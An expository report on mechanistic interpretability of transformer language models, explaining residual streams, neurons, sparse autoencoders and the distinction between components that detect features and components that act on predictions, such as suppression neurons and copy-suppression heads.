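# Action components and feature detectors in explanations of language model behavior

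## How a language model computes its next word, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every item that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, most of which use a design called the transformer. Developers choose the design and the training procedure. Training then sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and nobody specifies what any of them is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by studying the weights and the intermediate quantities that the model computes with them.

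Much of this research is about what a model represents, such as whether some part of it becomes active when the text is in French or when a sentence mentions a city. Other research is about how a part affects the calculation after it. For example, the part may lower the score of one word or make the whole prediction less certain. What a part represents can be quite different from the effect it has.

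### One token's path through a transformer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones. In the prompt "The capital of France is", the vector for the last token, "is", initially contains no information about France or capitals. By the end of the computation, the model has to predict "Paris" from that vector.

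Everything in between happens by addition. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers around this running vector, the residual stream. If $x_0$ is the starting vector and the model has $L$ layers, the final vector is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h}\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\Big)$$

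where $\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}$ is what attention head $h$ in layer $l$ adds and $\mathrm{MLP}^{l}$ is what that layer's feed-forward block adds. The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers, unless one of them adds the negative. Researchers therefore talk of components "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it. Reading means taking a dot product, which measures how far the stream points in a certain direction, and writing means adding a vector.

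Attention heads move information between positions, and no other part of the model does. At "is", a head compares a query vector, computed from that position, with a key vector from every position so far. A softmax, a formula given below, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1. These weights are the attention pattern. At position $i$ the head then writes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

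so if most of the weight $a_{ij}$ falls on "France", what arrives at "is" is mostly a transformed copy of the vector at "France". Different matrices govern where a head takes information from and what it takes. And because the weights always sum to 1, a head cannot attend to nothing.

The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

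A normalization step rescales the stream's vector to a standard size before each block reads it and again before the final prediction. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, used in Llama 2 and other models, skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that analysts often treat the divisor as a constant so that they can fold the step into the neighboring weights and keep the simple sum above. This hides any effect a component has through the divisor. For example, a neuron that writes a very long vector increases the divisor, which shrinks everything else in the stream.

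Last comes the unembedding, a matrix with one vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of $u_w$ with the normalized final vector is that token's logit $z_w$, and the softmax converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Suppose that the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome", with logits 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63.0, so the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounding accounts for the extra hundredth). The usual measure of how spread out such a distribution is, and so of how unsure the model is, is its entropy:

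$$H = -\sum_w p_w \ln p_w$$

Here the three terms are roughly 0.12, 0.25 and 0.07, which sum to an entropy of 0.44 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Complete certainty would give 0, and three equally likely tokens would give $\ln 3$, about 1.10.

Adding the same number to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the logits. Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 shrinks those differences, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83 nats. "Paris" is still the most likely word, but the model is much less confident in it. A component can therefore make a model less sure of its answer without favoring any other answer.

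Software around the model then picks a token from the distribution and appends it to the text, and the whole calculation runs again.

### The two sides of a neuron

A neuron in the MLP has a vector of input weights $w_{\text{in}}$, a bias $b$ and a vector of output weights $w_{\text{out}}$. Given the normalized stream $x$, it computes an activation and writes a multiple of its output vector:

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b), \qquad \Delta x = a\, w_{\text{out}}$$

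The nonlinearity $\sigma$ may be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a similar but smoother function such as GeLU. A neuron's input weights determine which inputs activate it, and its output weights determine its effects downstream (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*). The architecture does not require the two weight vectors to be related.

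As an example with invented numbers, suppose that at "is", $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is 3 and the bias is −1. With ReLU the activation is 2, so the neuron adds $2\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. Suppose also that the dot product of $w_{\text{out}}$ with the unembedding vector is −0.5 for "Paris" and 0 for each of the other two tokens. If we ignore later layers and the final normalization, the logit for "Paris" drops from 4 to 3 and its probability from 0.87 to 0.71. Someone who looked only at when this neuron fires might find that it fires in sentences about the French capital and call it a Paris neuron, even though it makes "Paris" less likely.

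Recent models mostly have a more elaborate neuron with a gate. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models with the SwiGLU version, which has two input vectors:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Swish is close to ReLU, except that it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that when the gate is strongly positive and $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is negative, the activation is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. The same gated neuron can therefore have opposite effects in two texts, even though its activation is large in magnitude in both.

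### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

Researchers had trouble even identifying what a neuron responds to, because most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In the small one-layer model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

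A leading explanation is superposition. Suppose a model represents each feature (a property such as "this text is in Korean") as a direction in its activations. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A model could therefore store many more features than it has neurons, though they would interfere somewhat, because each feature that is present also produces a small signal along the directions of others.

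*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions are then 72° apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbor. The benefit of keeping more features outweighs this interference only because the features are sparse, so neighbors seldom occur together and the nonlinearity can filter out small false readings.

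It is less certain that large language models work this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in these models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron that has to help with four equally common contexts, which never overlap and each have their own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that token correctly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favors the second neuron, which is polysemantic. The same team had tried to train models without superposition,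 even allowing only one active neuron at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The team then looked for better units in the activations of a model that had already been trained.

The tool it used was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$, taken from one place in the model, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The encoder computes how strongly each entry is active, and the decoder adds the entries up:

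$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder vector of unit $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $b_d$ and $b_i$ are biases. Many papers call these units features. Others prefer "latents", because "feature" already stands for several different ideas, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize

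$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

over a great many activation vectors. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Designers also usually hold each $d_i$ to length 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower its penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, with no gain in sparsity.

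Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096. Later designs mainly change how the SAE enforces sparsity, because the L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of latents that should be fully active. A Top-k SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. A related model, the transcoder, learns to predict an MLP's output from its input.

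Like a neuron, a latent has an input side and an output side, $e_i$ and $d_i$. But the training objective depends only on how well the latents rebuild $x$, not on how $x$ affects the model's prediction. Bricken and colleagues point this out and consider it an advantage, because it let them use downstream effects to check the latents they had found.

### How a latent gets its label

Training produces thousands or millions of latents, which are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record how strongly the latent fires on each token, and collect the passages where it fires most. A person or another language model then writes a label describing what these passages have in common. To test the label, researchers can give it to a person or model that hasn't seen the latent's activations and ask them to predict where the latent fires in new text.

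The method is common because it needs few resources and scales well, but Sharkey and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Top examples show a correlation between text and activation, but don't establish what causes the activation. They also depend on which text researchers searched. In one experiment on BERT, an older language model, annotators gave the same directions very different meanings when the examples came from different data sets. Arbitrarily chosen directions often get plausible labels too.

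The passages also show only what makes the latent fire, so a label written from them doesn't cover the latent's effects on later layers. Sharkey and colleagues recommend describing a component by both its causes and its effects where possible. Bricken and colleagues had asked for much the same in 2023, when they called a decomposition useful if people can interpret both when each unit is active and how it affects later layers, and if the two interpretations agree.

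### Probes, interventions and circuits

Researchers who already know which property they want to find can train a probe instead of using a dictionary. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations. To find sentiment, for example, they collect activations from positive and negative sentences and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about sentiment, but the model may not use it.

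Ablation tests whether a model's prediction depends on a component. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, and measures how the prediction changes. Using zero can give later layers inputs they never receive in normal operation, so part of the change may come from those unusual inputs rather than from the loss of the component. Activation patching is a variant in which the replacement comes from a different prompt. For example, a researcher might copy an activation from "The capital of Italy is" into the model's run on "The capital of France is" and see whether the answer shifts from "Paris" toward "Rome".

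Unlike ablation, which removes something, steering adds a multiple of some direction $v$ to the stream, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, while the model generates text. The researcher watches how the text changes. Ferrando and colleagues cite an experiment in which subtracting a sentiment direction was enough to produce text of the opposite sentiment.

Direct logit attribution requires no intervention. The final vector is a sum of component outputs, so each component's direct contribution to a token's logit is the dot product of its output with $u_w$, with the final normalization held fixed. The invented neuron's contribution of −1 to "Paris" is an example. The method misses a component's indirect effects, which come from changing the input to later layers. These could make up most of the effect of a component in an early layer.

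A circuit is a set of components or latents, and the connections between them, that together carry out one behavior. Researchers usually look for one by choosing a task and a set of prompts, patching or ablating parts of the model, and keeping the parts that affect the result. Programs can now do much of this search and return the parts and connections, but researchers then have to hypothesize what each part does and design an experiment to test it.

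## What makes a component a feature detector or an action component

A hypothesis about one part of a circuit can describe when the part becomes active or what happens when it does. For example, the label "text about Paris" describes when a latent fires, while "raises French city names" describes what it causes. Researchers often give only one of these descriptions, and readers tend to fill in the other.

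To keep the two apart, take a neuron or latent $c$ that has activation $a_c$ at some token and adds $a_c w_c$ to the residual stream. Its trigger is the condition under which $a_c$ is large. Its effect is the change that this addition makes to some later quantity $M$, such as a word's logit, the entropy of the prediction, or the attention that a later head pays to a certain token. Ablation measures the effect on a text $x$:

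$$\Delta_c(x) = M(x) - M(x \text{ with } a_c = 0)$$

A component is a feature detector if a short description of its trigger is enough to predict $a_c$ on new text. It is an action component if a short description of its effect is enough to predict $\Delta_c$ on new text. The descriptions have to be short because a list of every text on which a component fires would be accurate but explain nothing. Some components meet both definitions and some meet neither, so in practice the name depends on whether the trigger or the effect has the shorter description that still predicts well.

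The same definitions work for attention heads, but they need adjusting because a head writes a different vector each time. A head's trigger is whatever sets its attention pattern, and ablation removes everything the head writes.

### From the frog's eye to vision networks

The idea of a feature detector comes from research on animal vision. Physiologists had tested the fibers of the frog's optic nerve with small spots of light and sorted the fibers by whether they responded to light going on, going off, or both. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues used stimuli that matter more to a frog. They placed the animal in front of a metal hemisphere, moved objects across the inside with magnets, and recorded from single fibers.

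The fibers fell into four groups, which responded to lasting contrast, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming. A fiber from the second group fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across a color photograph of grass and flowers, but didn't fire when the experimenters fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The team was tempted to call the fibers in this group "bug perceivers".

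The frog lay still on a cork platform throughout the recordings, so they linked each fiber to a stimulus and not to anything the frog did in response. Horace Barlow, another physiologist who had worked on the frog's retina, later made this way of describing nerve cells into a general principle. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces the "dogmas" he proposed in 1972, one of which was that rapid firing means high certainty that the cell's "trigger feature" is present.

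Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) gave an early warning about this approach in *Network model of shape-from-shading*. They trained a small artificial network to compute the curvature of a surface from the shading in an image. The patterns of light that activated its units were very similar to those that activate certain cells in the visual cortex, which were then usually called edge detectors or bar detectors. Yet the network used these units to compute curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that it is hard to deduce what a neuron is for from its inputs alone, and argued that researchers should also study its "projective field", the connections it makes with neurons at later stages.

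Detectors were nonetheless the model for much of the later work on image-recognition networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. Their examples included units that respond to curves and one that responds to dog heads at any angle. They gave seven arguments that the curve detectors do detect curves. Most of these concern what activates the units. For example, images optimized to activate a unit contain curves, and as a curve rotates, one unit gradually stops responding while the next starts. Only one of the seven concerns how the network uses the units' output. It observes that later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors. This supports the label because the output is used in a way that fits what the units respond to, whereas it would have been puzzling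 if they had fed mainly into units for fur.

### Features that are actions

Language models produce text as well as read it, so describing their components only as detectors seemed incomplete. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn discussed this problem in a short note on which features would matter most for safety. The note appeared in July 2023 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of early ideas that the company asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. Olah and Jermyn let "feature" refer to properties of the input, intermediate representations of knowledge, and actions or outputs. They compared the action and output features to motor neurons, the nerve cells that make muscles contract.

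It can be better to describe a component by its effect than by what activates it, as with motor neurons. A hand muscle may contract because its owner is writing, scratching an itch or pulling away from a hot stove. A full list of what activates the muscle's motor neurons would be very long, while "contracts this muscle" is short and always true.

By 2023, language models already offered simple examples of action features, such as some neurons near the end of a model that complete a word the tokenizer has split into pieces. Olah and Jermyn conjectured that year that there might also be more abstract action features, which set off behavior lasting many tokens.

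Gurnee and colleagues applied the idea to neurons in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They defined action mechanisms, which this report calls action components, as components "better thought of as implementing an action" than as purely extracting or representing a feature.

Gurnee and colleagues first sorted neurons by their activations, and found neurons for single words, letters of the alphabet, position in the text and topics such as medicine. They then applied direct logit attribution to the output weights to estimate each neuron's effect on every token in the vocabulary. Prediction neurons raised the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, and suppression neurons lowered them. Partition neurons raised one part of the vocabulary and lowered the rest, for example separating tokens that begin with a space from those that don't. Other neurons mainly changed the model's confidence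 or switched an attention head off. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, later found counterparts of the prediction, suppression and partition neurons among SAE latents.

### Why the two names overlap

A component can be both a feature detector and an action component. A neuron that lowers the score of years also has input weights, so something must trigger it, and a curve detector has output weights and would be useless if they affected nothing. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, similarly treat a latent as a pair of encoder vector and decoder direction, whereas earlier work had usually identified it with its decoder direction alone. They note that either side may be interpretable without the other.

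Gurnee and colleagues' selection of neurons shows that the two categories overlap. They compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points and selected the neurons in one model that fired on nearly the same inputs as neurons in the others. Only 1–5% of neurons passed this test, which considered when neurons fired and ignored their output weights. Yet nearly all the late-layer neurons that passed raise the probability of a group of tokens, lower it, or raise one group's probability while lowering another's.

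The same study contains a formula that can compare the two sides of a neuron. Suppose that $v$ is a list of numbers, and that a proposed label marks each entry as a match ($y=1$) or not ($y=0$). If $\beta$ is the share of matches and $\sigma^2$ is variance, the label's score is

$$R = 1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

A score of 1 means that the label accounts for all the variation in the list, and 0 means that it accounts for none. $R$ scores a description of the neuron's trigger when $v$ holds its activation at each position in a text, and a description of its effect when $v$ holds its direct effect on each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues ran their automated tests on both kinds of list.

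A component may score low for every trigger label only because nobody has thought of the right one, so its category can change when someone finds a better description. The effect score measures only a component's direct effect on the logits. A neuron that changes the model's confidence or the behavior of a later head can score low even if its effect is easy to describe when $M$ is the entropy or the attention pattern.

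Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that a gated neuron reads and the vector it writes. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, only about a quarter of neurons wrote along a direction they also read, with a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5. For the other three quarters, the input weights give little indication of what the neuron adds. Within that first quarter, the sign also matters. Gerstner and Schütze distinguish enrichment neurons, which strengthen the direction they detect, from depletion neurons, which weaken it.

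Whether a latent's trigger or its effect is easier to describe can also depend on the layer. Liu and Deng checked whether each latent's encoder vector or decoder direction picked out a coherent group of tokens, such as variants of one word. In Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder vectors picked out such a group in the earliest layers, but almost none did after the first third of the model. The share of decoder directions that did started near zero and passed 50% at the last layer. The exact percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, but the shape of the decoder curve hardly changed when they varied the thresholds. So in this model, tokens can describe the triggers of many early latents and the effects of many late ones. In Google's Gemma 2 models, which use the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them, the encoder and decoder curves were similar.

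### Three hard cases

A researcher could describe a latent that fires just before a model writes "green" as a detector of contexts where "green" comes next, or as a component that makes "green" more likely. The two descriptions are equally short, so if both are accurate, the result is a tie.

Gerstner and Schütze found neurons much like this in OLMo-7B, an open research model. One activates when the residual stream already points toward "review", and pushes it further in that direction. It fires strongly on the line break after an e-book's description, where a review often begins. Another fires on "Oh" in places where "Oh, well" makes sense, and makes "well" more likely. Each neuron's trigger is much simpler to describe by the word the model is about to predict than by the token on which the neuron fires, since a line break has nothing to do with reviews.

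Establishing this kind of tie requires evidence of both when the latent fires and how it affects the output, and the firing pattern provides only the first. A latent that fires before every "green" could raise the logit of "green", lower it, or leave it unchanged and affect only later tokens. The top-activating passages would look the same in each case. Ablating the latent would distinguish the cases, because the logit of "green" would fall if the latent had been raising it, rise if the latent had been lowering it, and otherwise stay the same.

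Gurnee and colleagues found an example of the second case, a neuron that lowers the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, most of which appear in text as years. It fires far more often when the next token is a year. They hypothesize that the neuron fires when a year is plausible but not certain. The model has several neurons that raise the scores of years and several that lower them, and they suggest that the neurons' errors may partly cancel, leaving a better-calibrated estimate.

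We can illustrate the score $R$ for such a neuron with invented numbers. Suppose that one vocabulary token in ten is a year. The neuron changes the logits of years by −1 on average and those of other tokens by 0, with a variance of 0.01 within each group. The gap between the groups adds $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1^2 = 0.09$, so the total variance is 0.10 and "affects years" scores $1 - 0.01/0.10 = 0.9$. Now suppose that a year comes next at one position in ten, and that the activation averages 1.2 at those positions and 0.2 elsewhere, with a variance of 0.5 within each group. The total variance is 0.59, so "fires when a year comes next" scores only about 0.15. With these numbers, the neuron is an action component. It is more active on average before a year, but a reader who guessed its effect from the trigger label would probably expect it to raise the logits of years, when it lowers them.

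The third case is hypothetical. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines a model that runs an internal procedure in a loop and keeps a counter of the repetitions. The counter has a simple job, but it corresponds to nothing in the text the model reads and to no word it might write. Researchers therefore could not find a sensible label for it from the passages where it fires or from its effect on the logits.

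The definitions still apply if the descriptions can mention other components. The counter's trigger would be "one more round of the procedure has finished", and its effect would be "the procedure stops after enough rounds". To write either description, someone would first have to find the procedure. Smith sees no reason to rule out such counters in language models, but doesn't claim that they exist. Smith would be surprised if every variable inside a model matched something in its input or output.

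Liu and Deng studied real latents whose effects stay inside the model. They looked for latents whose decoder directions strongly affect where the next layer's heads attend, whether or not those directions match any token. They then removed these latents one at a time and compared each one's effect with that of another latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. For latents that affect a position's attention query, the median effect on the targeted attention was between 43 and 2,161 times as large as the comparison latent's, depending on the model and layer. These latents clearly act on attention, but establishing what the redirected attention is for would take further work, as it would with the loop counter.

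Smith also studied the circuit that small Pythia models use to keep track of whether a noun is singular or plural across a relative clause. Several latents seemed to carry just that information, but the passages that activated them most strongly across a whole data set suggested a narrower meaning. Smith argues that within the circuit they still mean "singular" or "plural", because that is how the circuit uses them.

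### An active concept may not be driving behavior

The difference between trigger and effect matters most when a label sounds like a description of behavior. A model must represent fraud in some way to summarize a news story about it or to refuse to write a fraudulent email, so a latent labeled "fraud" could be just as active in those cases as when the model is helping to commit fraud.

A first-order approximation shows what the activation leaves out. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, its effect on $M$ is roughly

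$$\Delta_i \approx f_i \,(d_i \cdot \nabla M)$$

where $\nabla M$ is the gradient, a vector giving how fast $M$ changes as each entry of the residual stream changes. The trigger determines $f_i$. The gradient depends on the rest of the model and on the rest of the text. With an activation of 5, the effect is +1 if the dot product is 0.2, nothing if it is 0, and −1 if it is −0.2. The same latent, firing equally strongly, can therefore push toward an output in one text, be irrelevant to it in another and push against it in a third.

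An accurate detector of fraud-related text is still useful, for instance for finding conversations that deserve a closer look. To show that the model is acting on the concept, a researcher also has to change the latent and see whether the model's behavior changes.

### Three ways to miss an action component

People who say that interpretability misses action components may mean that its methods don't find these components, find them but mislabel them, or label them correctly but don't explain how they work.

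An SAE dictionary might lack action components altogether, for two reasons. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the dictionary can omit a direction that contributes little to the activation vector, even if that direction has a large effect on the output. Training also favors having few latents active at once, which discourages components that operate on most tokens. Still, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, and argues that they are real features of the model.

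Smith raises the more basic possibility that there is no single component to find. A network could move knights correctly in chess through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, without representing the rule for knights anywhere. A larger dictionary wouldn't find a component for the rule in such a network.

Mislabeling is a fault in the naming procedure, and researchers can correct it without training a new dictionary. For example, an SAE might contain a latent that makes the model less likely to output years. An automatic labeler shown only the passages where the latent fires would call it "years". This is a practical problem for steering, because anyone who amplified the latent to get more dates would get fewer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad et al., 2025) separates "input features", which capture patterns in the text, from "output features", which mainly influence the tokens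 that the model generates.

A correct label can leave the mechanism unexplained. Smith gives the example of a latent for Arabic. Its existence shows how the model stores the fact that a text is in Arabic, but not how the model recognizes the language. The latent might respond only to Arabic letters, or also to grammar, which would be much harder to explain. Similarly, "makes the model less confident" may accurately describe a neuron's action, but it doesn't explain how adding one vector to the residual stream spreads probability over more words.

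Each of these failures has to be studied in a different way. Finding a latent that lowers the probability of years shows that an SAE can capture such a component, but the latent's automatic label may still be wrong. Researchers can test a corrected label by amplifying the latent and checking whether years become less likely. Explaining what activates the latent and how it produces its effect would require studying the connections into and out of it.

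## Components that raise, lower and restore particular predictions

Many of the best-understood action components change the logits of particular tokens. In 2022, Geva and colleagues argued that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts, with neurons raising the logits of related tokens. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues agreed that neurons promote groups of tokens, but located this activity in the later layers and found that many neurons there lower a group's logits instead.

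### Classifying neurons by their effect on the vocabulary

Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding gives a list $v$ with one entry for each token, $v_w = u_w \cdot w_{\text{out}}$. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, which is too many lists to read by hand, so Gurnee and colleagues summarized each list with three statistics. If $\mu$ is the mean of the entries, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the vocabulary, these are

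$$\text{variance} = \sigma^2, \qquad \text{skew} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right], \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Subtracting 3 from the kurtosis makes it zero for a normal distribution. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) explains that high kurtosis means the neuron acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, and that the sign of the skew shows whether it promotes or suppresses those few. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but the skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. A partition neuron has high variance because it promotes or suppresses most of the vocabulary.

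For example, suppose a neuron subtracts 1 from the logits of 10 tokens in a vocabulary of 1,000 and leaves the others unchanged. The variance is about 0.01, the skew is −9.8 and the kurtosis is 95, so this is a suppression neuron. If it added 1 to the same 10 logits, only the sign of the skew would change, and it would be a prediction neuron. A neuron that adds 0.5 to half of the vocabulary and subtracts 0.5 from the other half has a variance of 0.25, about 25 times as large, with a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of −2.

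These statistics don't show whether the affected tokens have anything in common. A neuron that lowers ten unrelated tokens gets the same numbers as one that lowers ten pronouns, so someone still has to look at the tokens or test a label against them. Like the score $R$ in the previous section, these statistics also miss the effect of entropy neurons, which change the model's confidence.

### Late layers turn from promoting to suppressing

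In all five of the GPT-2 Medium models that Gurnee and colleagues examined, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the halfway point, then the last few layers shifted suddenly toward suppression neurons. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them, which might have produced this pattern, so the team repeated the analysis on five models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same.

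*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found the same order in larger and smaller versions of GPT-2, in Pythia and in Microsoft's Phi models. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons outnumbered them at the end. The density of both kinds was several times higher in the Phi models than in GPT-2 and Pythia.

The last stage, which Lad and colleagues call "residual sharpening", doesn't always sharpen the prediction. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the unfinished residual stream, to estimate what each model would predict after every layer. In some Pythia models the entropy of this intermediate prediction rose in the final layers. Suppression neurons can make a model more confident in its first choice by lowering the runners-up, or less confident by lowering the first choice itself.

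It may seem odd for training to produce neurons that lower the right answer. The year-suppressing neuron described earlier is far more active when a year does come next, and Gurnee and colleagues saw the same tendency in other suppression neurons. A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a neuron could still be useful. Suppose that a year follows in 70% of certain contexts, but the prediction neurons have pushed its probability to 95%. The model's average loss is then

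$$-0.7 \ln 0.95 - 0.3 \ln 0.05 \approx 0.93$$

At a probability of 70%, the loss would be 0.61. A neuron that lowers the probability of years in these contexts therefore improves the model's predictions on average, even though it makes them worse in seven cases out of ten.

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that neurons that promote and neurons that suppress the same tokens partly cancel one another's errors, an idea known as the ensemble hypothesis. To test one consequence of it, Lad and colleagues collected 24-token passages, half of which continued with "-ing", and trained probes to identify these passages from the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model. Probes on groups of prediction neurons were more accurate than the model.

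This result fits the hypothesis, since combining the neurons would not help if they all carried the same information. But it doesn't show that the model combines them as the probe does. The probe also had an easier task, because it chose between two answers while the model chose among all tokens.

### Suppression in gated models

Gated neurons are harder to classify this way because their activations can be strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B whose output weights point away from "when". Going by skew alone, it would be classified as a suppression neuron. But its strongest activations are negative, and subtracting a vector that points away from "when" makes "when" more likely.

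They estimated the usual sign of each neuron's activation from the angle between its two input vectors, a method they don't consider very reliable. By this count, OLMo-7B has 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons, out of about 352,000 neurons. Both kinds occur mostly in the final layers, as in GPT-2. The surplus of prediction neurons could be real or could result from wrongly estimated signs.

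Gerstner and Schütze also found evidence of late suppression that doesn't depend on the vocabulary. In each of the 12 gated models they studied, with up to 9 billion parameters, the median cosine similarity between a neuron's $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end, so late neurons tended to weaken a direction that they read. This pattern differs from the late surplus of suppression neurons, because in GPT-2 the neurons that weaken a direction they read are mostly in the earlier layers.

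One of these late neurons often fires strongly on punctuation just before "meanwhile" or "instead", and lowers the model's prediction of "again", which has a similar meaning. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this keeps the model from choosing the wrong one of these related words. After "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the neuron's activation is slightly negative, which raises the prediction of "again". A label such as "suppresses 'again'" would therefore fit the neuron's strongest activations but not some of the weaker ones.

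Some newer models run the same block of layers several times before producing a token. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), most of these looped models have their prediction and suppression neurons in the closing layers, which run only once. In Ouro, however, some of these neurons are in the repeated block, so the first layers of each new pass must convert the vector back from a form suited to choosing an output token.

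### How one attention head suppresses copying

An attention head can act on different tokens in each text, unlike a suppression neuron, which always acts on the same ones. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero), which lowers the prediction of whichever token the model is about to repeat by mistake.

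Suppose the prompt is "All's fair in love and". Words that have appeared in a text are likely to appear again, and the layers before head 10.7 predict "love" as the next token. At "and", the head's query vector reflects this prediction and matches the key vector of the earlier "love", so the head attends there and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". Since probabilities must sum to 1, this raises the probability of every other token, so the head can make the correct token, "war", more likely without any information about the proverb.

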